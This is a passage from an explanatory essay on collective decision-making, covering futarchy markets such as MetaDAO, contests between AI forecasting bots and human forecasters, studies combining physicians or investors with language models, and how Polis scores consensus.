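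The standard corporate example is a market that estimates a company's share price if it keeps its chief executive and if it replaces them. Shareholders already agree on the measure, and the stock exchange publishes it every day. In a conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson said he would create such markets for Fortune 500 companies if he had the money. Few organisations have wanted to try them, which he blames on the internal politics of decision-making. Companies have experimented more with ordinary forecasting markets, but Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) describes the early trials of prediction markets as small.

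Manifold users tested futarchy by letting conditional markets choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match against another user. They won 4–3, but random moves would have given them an even chance of winning.

Futarchy's real use is mostly in cryptocurrency, by decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs hold money and make decisions through software on a blockchain, and their members own tradeable tokens. MetaDAO, which started in November 2023, runs futarchy for itself and for other DAOs. It measures success by the price of the organisation's token. For each proposal, people trade the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. According to Alea Research, the DAO can set how long trading lasts, the minimum amount of money in the market, and how far the "pass" price must exceed the "fail" price for a proposal to pass. The software compares average prices over time, so a brief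 spike counts for less.

MetaDAO's markets have made decisions that matter to the people involved. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* lists a services contract worth at least $23,000 a month and a pay deal that gives the two founders salaries of $90,000, plus up to 10% of the tokens if the tokens' total value reaches $5 billion. Under another proposal, MetaDAO hired Hanson as an adviser for 0.1% of the tokens, so he now has a financial interest in futarchy's success. BTC-Echo's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check*, which is enthusiastic about the token as an investment, reports that markets have also forced organisations to return their funds to investors against the founders' wishes.

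The sums are still modest. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 report by the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, counts 22 DAOs in which decision markets govern a total of $50.5 million, an average of about $2.3 million each. The money that markets control is a poor guide to how much people trade. Galaxy's earlier report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, put total trading in MetaDAO's decision markets since May 2024 at $2.26 million. One of the DAOs, Sanctum, had attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though some may have come in the hope of free tokens. MetaDAO has since tried to deepen its markets by setting aside part of the money that new projects raise. Pine Analytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counted six such fundraisings in that quarter, up from one in each of the previous quarters.

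Small markets are easier to manipulate, and the person who writes a proposal may have a strong interest in passing it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways for a proposer to raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders. These are detailed attack designs, not records of actual thefts, but they imply that someone has to screen proposals. MetaDAO already has people who can do this. Any three of its six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal, according to Blockworks.

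It is hard to judge whether these markets choose well, because nobody sees what a token would have been worth if the decision had gone the other way. Randomly rejecting 5% of winning proposals would provide a comparison, but an organisation would need about twenty winning proposals to expect even one rejection.

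## Can AI systems replace a crowd of human forecasters?

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports, while the forecasting company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and delivers it in ten minutes. At that price, an organisation can ask questions for which it would never hire human forecasters. Whether AI systems can also replace human forecasters on its most important questions depends on their accuracy.

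### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes it through the research step by step. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, enters simple bots of its own, which typically combine a language model with a news search. The model receives the question, the exact rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Metaculus instructs it to work out how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, then to describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to, and finally to give a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

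Commercial systems do much more research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying FutureSearch's system on a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had opened 16 websites and started three subagents, separate runs of the model that each research part of the question. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's timetable left little room for trials and approval, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

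A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score these answers until 2040, and all three forecasters could have relied on much the same public sources.

One run of a model can go wrong by chance, so many developers combine several runs. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, uses several search services in parallel and combines repeated runs, according to its developer. Another entry, nostreambot, takes the median forecast of models from different companies. It includes xAI's Grok partly because Grok's forecasts correlate only weakly with the others'. As with human judges, adding a model that makes different mistakes can improve the combined forecast more than adding another copy of the best one.

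Developers can also rerun a bot on past questions, giving it only information from before the event, to see whether a change in its instructions would have improved its forecasts. They can repeat this as often as they like, whereas human forecasters can't forget outcomes they already know. The language model may have learned the outcome during its training, though, so the strongest tests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

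### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has run such tests since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of the site's best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers on the shared questions. Each team's forecast was its members' median on yes-or-no questions and an average of their probability distributions on numerical questions.

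The teams' head-to-head score compares the probabilities they gave to whatever actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Suppose the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

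| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means 99.7% as much. The bots had shown no clear improvement across the first four contests, so the change by spring 2026 was abrupt.

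The difference between the teams was not statistically significant in either 2026 contest, but one team may still have been better. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. A small real advantage for either side could easily produce the same result. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either the Pros or the bots could have been up to about 6 points better.

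The spring result was more precise, but not precise enough to show who was better. Scores varied so much from question to question that Metaculus would have needed about 800 questions, eight times as many as it had, for a 1.25-point advantage to be significant. The data do rule out a gap as large as the 20 points of mid-2025, at least on the kinds of questions Metaculus asked.

An average can also hide differences in how the teams forecast. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 70%, if such events happened three times out of four, the Pros would win 75% of the questions, but the two teams' average scores would be almost identical.

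Individual rankings favour people more. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and Wilson reports that four did in summer. Metaculus considers such rankings less reliable than the team comparison, because the more individuals there are, the more likely it is that luck puts some of them in the wrong place. Still, they suggest that in spring the bots needed to work as a team to come so close. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. (Top forecasters also use AI for research, so the Pros are probably not a purely human benchmark.)

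### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the Pros. In spring, too, performance fell as the team grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around fifty.

Correlated errors explain part of this. More than a third of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and used different language models but essentially the same prompt. Bots that use the same prompt, or similar models and news services, will often miss the same thing. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of equally good bots would together be only as accurate as two independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of judges.

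Adding bots whose errors are correlated doesn't improve a group forecast, and adding weaker bots makes it worse if they get the same weight as strong ones. In a median of 274 forecasts, the ten best bots have less than 4% of the votes, so the result mostly reflects the typical bot. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by giving much more weight to forecasters with good records. A team of bots probably needs similar weighting, or a few strong members that make different mistakes.

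### An AI system wins the Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to people who had not been aboard. Forecasters earned more points the longer they stayed close to the right answer, which probably helps a program that can check the news every day.

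Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot. He says he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that most of the skill now comes from language models that anyone can use, though luck could also explain much of a single win.

The Cup has only about fifty questions. Partway through the summer contest, only two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. When many bots enter, the top bot may just be the luckiest. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Metaculus (2026) doesn't offer bots prizes in the Cup, so some developers may not have entered their best systems. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches. The Cup shows that an AI system can finish ahead of hundreds of people in open competition,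 but it doesn't show that the average AI entrant is better than the average skilled person.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems on yes-or-no questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites or based on data such as share prices and economic statistics.

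ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, but the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered later questions. The institute therefore has to adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions and estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the later ones. Many of the confidence intervals overlap. For one AI system, Cassi, a test for a difference from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence of a difference. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters, which would be a much better test.

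Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions are unlike those its clients ask. For example, a forecaster can largely answer whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record from climate data. It also objected that some systems may just copy market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that copies an accurate price will score well, but its forecast adds nothing for someone who can see the price. This objection applies less to the Metaculus contest, at least to the comparison with the Pros, because the bots didn't have access to the Pros' forecasts.

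AI systems may stop improving at forecasting once they match superforecasters, or they may go on to surpass them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, arguing that much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, discusses a 2010 study that supports this view, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. He replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, through salary caps for example, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. The contests so far can't settle the question, because they only show AI drawing level with superforecasters.

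### Language models against market prices

A market price is harder to beat than an average person's forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 questions from the play-money site Manifold, without letting them search the web. It combined their answers using simple rules, such as the mean and median, and using formulas that weighted each model based on earlier questions. The weighted formulas did better than the simple rules and any single model.

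The crowd of models was still substantially less accurate than the market. The market remained more accurate even when Douven used its price from the date each model's training data ended, so that traders had no later news than the models. He concluded that the models are worse than the market at combining scattered information.

The same study shows why old questions make a poor test. On the main set of questions, the most advanced models appeared to be 35.8% better than small ones, but on 94 questions that had resolved after every model's training ended, their lead was only 8.9%. Much of the apparent skill may have come from having already seen the answers. Douven also describes an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues that avoided this problem by asking about future events. The median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people,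 but with only 31 questions the experiment could have missed a considerable difference.

Neither study tests the systems that won the Cup, which search for news and use newer models. A Trinity College Dublin study of the 2026 football World Cup offers a closer comparison. Partway through the tournament, AI forecasters averaged 158 points below the betting odds and people averaged 725 below, according to The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026). The gap between AI and people was smaller among those who had forecast more than half the matches. Football odds are unusually hard to beat because they already include team news, injuries and the work of professional modellers.

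Some developers have models from different companies each investigate part of a question and then debate the answer. This could improve the forecast if the models have found different evidence, just as a remark about one tributary improved the flood model at Pickering. If they have all read the same articles, the debate adds little information, and agreement may only make them more confident. According to Hindustan Times, it is unclear whether such additions give AI its advantage over people. To find out, developers would have to test the same models on new questions and compare their forecasts after the debate with a plain average of their forecasts before it.

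### Claims of trading profits

The most striking claims come from people who trade with AI. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. FutureSearch claims to have gained 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that started at $100,000. Alexander met another founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, though that could be luck.

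Alexander believes the founders, but the figures are mostly their own, and all of them have something to sell. Developers whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it. Even if the profits are real, they don't prove that AI forecasts better than the best people. A trader makes money by finding wrong prices, and a program can look for them in hundreds of obscure markets every week, while a person might need hours for one. The founder who had started with $35 also told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his gains, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

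Summer's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon. If he is right, comparing AI with market prices will increasingly mean comparing one AI system with others.

### What people still add

Someone has to decide what to forecast. In the contests described here, people wrote the questions or chose their sources, and the ambiguity about colds shows that a question's wording can change the answer. AI can help write questions too, and Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced systems now formulate their own. But deciding which outcomes matter enough to ask about is partly a matter of preference, and forecasting more accurately doesn't give a system authority over that decision.

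AI may be worst at conditional questions, the kind decision-makers most need answered. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was still working on a benchmark to measure this, so for now the evidence that people keep an advantage is limited to an old test and expert opinion.

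There is even less evidence about long-range judgement. Research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is evidence of human skill over months, and the Cup's questions also cover only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes people still do better over years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

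Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with verification of data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. He supports the effort to get such a treaty and chose not to give up on it, arguing that the question was too unusual for these systems. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their answer the first time it seriously conflicted with his own view.

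People's clearest remaining advantage is access to unpublished information. The residents of Pickering knew which stream carried the water, and the French trader on Polymarket paid for polls that nobody else had. An AI system can use such information only if someone collects it and passes it on. Mantic already gives its system data from behind paywalls, so part of this advantage can be bought. Experience that people can't easily put into words is harder to transfer, but it may matter less than forecasters used to think. De Neufville now thinks that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system can do more of that analysis, and for one Cup question it worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

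## Do people and AI together judge better than either alone?

An AI system that forecasts better than people might do even better with their help. Weaker judges are useful if they make mistakes on different questions from the stronger one, or in different directions. People and AI are complementary if together they judge better than either does alone. This depends on how accurate each is and how similar their errors are.

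### How different do the errors have to be?

Suppose an AI system and a panel of residents both estimate how high a river will peak in each of a series of storms. Neither tends to guess too high or too low overall. The AI's errors have a variance of 1 and the residents' errors a variance of 1.5, so the AI is the better judge. An organiser takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving the residents a weight of w and the AI the rest. Write a for the AI's typical error and p for the people's (the square roots of the variances), and r for the correlation between the errors. The variance of the combined error is

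(1 − w)²a² + w²p² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·p

A very small weight for the residents changes this by about −2w(a² − r·a·p). That is an improvement only if r·a·p is smaller than a², or in other words if

r < a / p

Including the weaker judge's estimate helps only if the correlation between the two judges' errors is below the ratio of the stronger judge's typical error to the weaker judge's, which here is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. If giving the weaker judge a tiny weight doesn't help, a larger weight won't either.

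For example, suppose the AI's estimate is 10 cm too high in some storms. If r is 0.3, the residents' estimates for those storms will be only about 4 cm too high on average, so including them brings the combined figure closer to the truth. If r is 0.9, their estimates will be about 11 cm too high on average, so including them makes the combined figure less accurate.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the residents | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
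|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.18 |

The AI alone has a variance of 1. At a correlation of 0.7, adding the residents' estimate can still reduce that slightly, but an organiser who simply averages the two estimates will do worse than the AI alone. Equal weights help only if the correlation is below about 0.61.

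As AI improves, its errors must be less correlated with the residents' errors for the residents to add anything. If the variance of the AI's errors dropped to 0.5, the residents could help only if the correlation were below 0.58. When two judges are equally accurate, combining them helps at any correlation below 1. The best team of forecasting bots now scores about as well as Metaculus's professionals, so an average of their forecasts should in principle beat both.

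### The average result is a loss

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of the scores. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Malone had long argued for adding computers to human groups, so he had no obvious reason to want that result.

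The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations did worse at choosing among fixed options than at open-ended work such as writing, where they showed a gain of 0.19, though that gain could have been chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues used the experiment's own results to decide whether people or AI did better alone, so luck sometimes inflated the score that the combination had to beat. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to the combination, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation.

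Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier ones. The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but still fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

This update is less reliable than its size suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the rest can't show whether the people added anything. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

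### Doctors and language models

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead used a formula to combine diagnoses from physicians and AI. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals try to diagnose each other's cases, along with more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each ranked the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. Software translated all the answers into standard medical codes so that different names for the same disease counted as one answer.

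A diagnosis earned one point for being first on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The formula multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on other cases. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists heart failure and then pneumonia. Pneumonia gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, heart failure 1.2 and the clot 0.5, so the combined answer is pneumonia, although the model ranked it second.

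Adding one physician improved the results of each of the five models, even though four of the models were better than the average physician. It also improved the results of all five models combined. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Having many possible answers also helped. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but with more than 83,000 disorders to choose from, wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones match.

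This is the best evidence here that people and AI together judge better than either alone, but the models tested are now more than two years old. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so it would probably help today's models even less. The platform's editors may also have preferred instructive cases to very common or very difficult ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller improvements in real clinics.

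### Betting on whether studies will replicate

Markets can combine people and machines too. In April 2023, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran markets on whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). Ninety-seven researchers in the relevant fields traded alongside simple programs (not language models) that had learned from 402 earlier replications to look for features such as a paper's statistics and where it was published. Hanson's logarithmic market maker set the prices.

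Chakravorti and colleagues also ran human-only markets for three fields. The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome, so lower is better. Pricing everything at 50 cents would score 0.5.

| Field | People alone | People and programs | Programs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
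| Average | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.484 |

In the fields with human-only markets, the mixed market beat the programs alone, but on average it did not beat people alone. In the other three fields, the mixed market beat the programs in political science and lost to them in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so one result can change the ranking. The mixed market's lead over people in sociology comes from a single study, which replicated although the human traders had priced it at 23 cents. The paper records their forecast as "replicated", so either the price or the forecast must be wrong. If the price was really 77 cents, people did about as well in sociology as the mixed market.

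Chakravorti and colleagues call hybrid markets a plausible approach, and these results support little more than that. The psychology markets also show how poorly chosen weights can waste good judgement. People alone did well there, but the mixed market did no better than the programs alone. Each program had $500 to trade with, while each person had $25 per market. The organisers had adjusted other settings to balance the influence of people and programs, but apparently not enough.

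### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a forecasting contest in which people did not help the best AI. The contest used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models compared every pair of projects, using anonymous 500-word summaries, and predicted which would raise more. 346 managers each judged a share of the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

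The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.74 correlation with the money the projects raised. The correlation was 0.45 for the best investor's ranking and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. Combining the best investor with the best model gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Combining two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, though an improvement that small could have been chance.

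The size of that drop fits a rough calculation. If two rankings have correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 with the outcome and a correlation of c with each other, giving them equal weight produces a correlation of about

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2c)

Csaszar and colleagues report values of c between roughly 0.2 and 0.58 for the investors and the top models. At 0.58 the formula gives 0.67, which matches the result, and even the best weights would have added almost nothing to the model's 0.74. At 0.2 the formula gives 0.77, so an equally skilled investor who saw the projects differently from the model could have improved on that 0.74.

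Thirty projects are too few to be sure that the investor did any harm. The benchmark was also the best model, which nobody could have chosen with confidence beforehand because it was known only after the money had come in. When Csaszar and colleagues tested the models on a second set of projects, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the first. People have more reason to combine several models when they can't tell which one is best.

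Doctors and investors thus had opposite effects, although in both studies people and models worked from the same written information. The doctors were much closer to the models in skill than the investors were. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models missed it in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. The diagnosis formula also learned its weights from other cases. Errors in diagnosis can scatter among many wrong answers, whereas everyone who chooses wrongly between two ventures picks the same one.

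### When people see the advice

If a doctor reads an AI system's answer before deciding, she, rather than a formula, has to combine it with her own judgment. The result depends on how many of her mistakes the advice corrects and how many of her correct answers it leads her to abandon. Suppose she is right in 60% of cases on her own. If she fixes 40% of her mistakes and abandons 10% of her correct answers, she gains 16 percentage points and loses 6, ending at 70%. But if the AI alone is right in 80% of cases, patients would do better if its answers were used without her changes.

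Real correction rates are similar. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses with AI help, but occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

An experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues shows how much the accuracy of people working with AI depends on knowing when to defer to it. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, less than if they had accepted all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88% on the reviews, 19 points more than people with AI did, and about 95% on the birds,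 5 points more.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people are worst at judging when to defer to the AI on the tasks where they most need its help. Some rely too heavily on the AI's suggestion and stop looking for other information, while others ignore good advice because they dislike automation.

People can lose the benefit of a machine partner just by knowing that it is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment with a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when those partners were told they were playing a bot.

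In the 2024 analysis, showing people why the AI gave its answer or how confident it was made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the experiments that provided them may have differed in other ways.

AI seems to help doctors more when it is set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, and the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians the same cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs and comment on both. These clinicians scored 82% to 85%, against 75%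 with ordinary resources. They did no better than the AI alone, which scored either 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures).

### Does a shared AI make people think alike?

Advice that helps every member of a group can still make the group's judgment worse. Suppose 20 people make independent estimates whose errors each have a variance of 4, and all of them consult an AI system whose errors have a variance of 1. If each person averages their own estimate with the AI's, the variance of an individual's error falls from 4 to 1.25. But everyone now shares the AI's mistakes, so the variance of the group's average rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The correlation between members' errors has risen from 0 to 0.2, and by the formula for correlated judges, averaging these 20 people is now only about as accurate as averaging four independent people with the same individual accuracy.

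Chakravorti and colleagues cite experiments by Fügener and others (2021) showing that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while harming the wisdom of the crowd. When Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) let people get story ideas from a language model, readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. A group looking for one good idea among many then has less variety to choose from, even if each member is pleased with the help.

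Giving members different AI systems solves only part of the problem. In the venture tournament, the rankings from most versions of GPT-5 correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97, so switching between versions from one company would add little variety. Zöller and colleagues' five models came from five companies but still tended to share mistakes that physicians didn't make.

Other AI systems and people can also sway an AI system's answers. The evidence on groups of AI agents is still thin, but Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found conformity among language models that exchange answers, and another study in which moderately sparse connections between models worked best. Everett and colleagues measured how far a model's answers shift towards a clinician's. They told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view. When the clinician's answers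 were already in the conversation, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If shared advice makes people's errors more alike, one remedy could be for people to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues' trial tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to consult the AI either at the start or after answering on their own. Answering first didn't help. Clinicians who answered first scored 82%, against 85% for those who began with the AI, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who began with the AI scored about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

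The trial scored each clinician separately, so it is a poor guide to what a group should do. An individual who is less accurate than the AI may well gain by following it closely, but independence helps when someone combines several people's answers. If the organiser in the example collected the 20 estimates before anyone consulted the AI, then gave the AI's estimate a sixth of the weight, the variance would be about 0.17, compared with 0.2 for the crowd without the AI and 0.3 for the crowd that consulted it first. The AI should also answer without seeing what people wrote, or its estimate will partly repeat theirs.

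People and AI can also divide the work. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, although only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for a second doctor's opinion only when the first doctor disagrees with the models or has little confidence. This would save doctors' time, but it would miss cases where the doctor and the models make the same mistake.

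All of these designs work better for an organisation that keeps records. A hospital that stores doctors' and models' separate answers, and later learns the true diagnoses, can estimate how accurate each is and how often both are wrong on the same case. Without the separate answers, it can't tell whether its doctors are correcting the AI or just agreeing with it. It has to repeat these estimates whenever it changes models, because a more accurate model lowers the threshold that its doctors have to meet.

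## How can software find common ground among thousands of people?

Unlike a diagnosis, a town's choice between cycle lanes and parking spaces has no correct answer to check. Software can instead look for proposals that people on different sides would accept. This approach, called bridging, ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree rather than by their total support. Governments use a bridging system called Polis to consult the public, and the social network X uses one called Community Notes to add context to misleading posts.

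### From votes to a map

Polis is open-source software from 2012. An organiser sets a topic and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for quarrels. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who created the software, present it in *Polis* as a way to scale up deliberation. It is closer to aggregation, because participants can give reasons in their statements but can't respond to each other's.

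Few participants in a Polis conversation see every statement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, but the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

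Next, a method called principal component analysis reduces the columns to two. It finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most and makes that the first axis of a map, then makes the second axis in the same way from the differences that remain. If people who want cycle lanes also tend to want fewer car parks and slower traffic, a single axis can capture all three. People who vote alike end up close together on the map.

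Polis then divides the map into groups. It starts with a few provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. It tries between two and five groups and picks the number that fits best.

### Why 60% and 60% beats 90% and 20%

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, explains the consensus score in *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

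agreement rate = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting for too much. A statement with one vote, an agree, gets a rate of 67% instead of 100%. Multiplying the groups' rates gives the score. With two groups of 98 voters, three statements might fare like this:

| Statement | Agrees in group A | Agrees in group B | Agreement rates | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
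| First | 89 | 19 | 90%, 20% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Second | 59 | 59 | 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Third | 94 | 29 | 95%, 30% | 62.5% | 0.285 |

The first two statements have similar averages, but the second scores twice as high. It also scores higher than the third, which has more supporters in total. A small group united against a statement can lower its score even if everyone else supports it.

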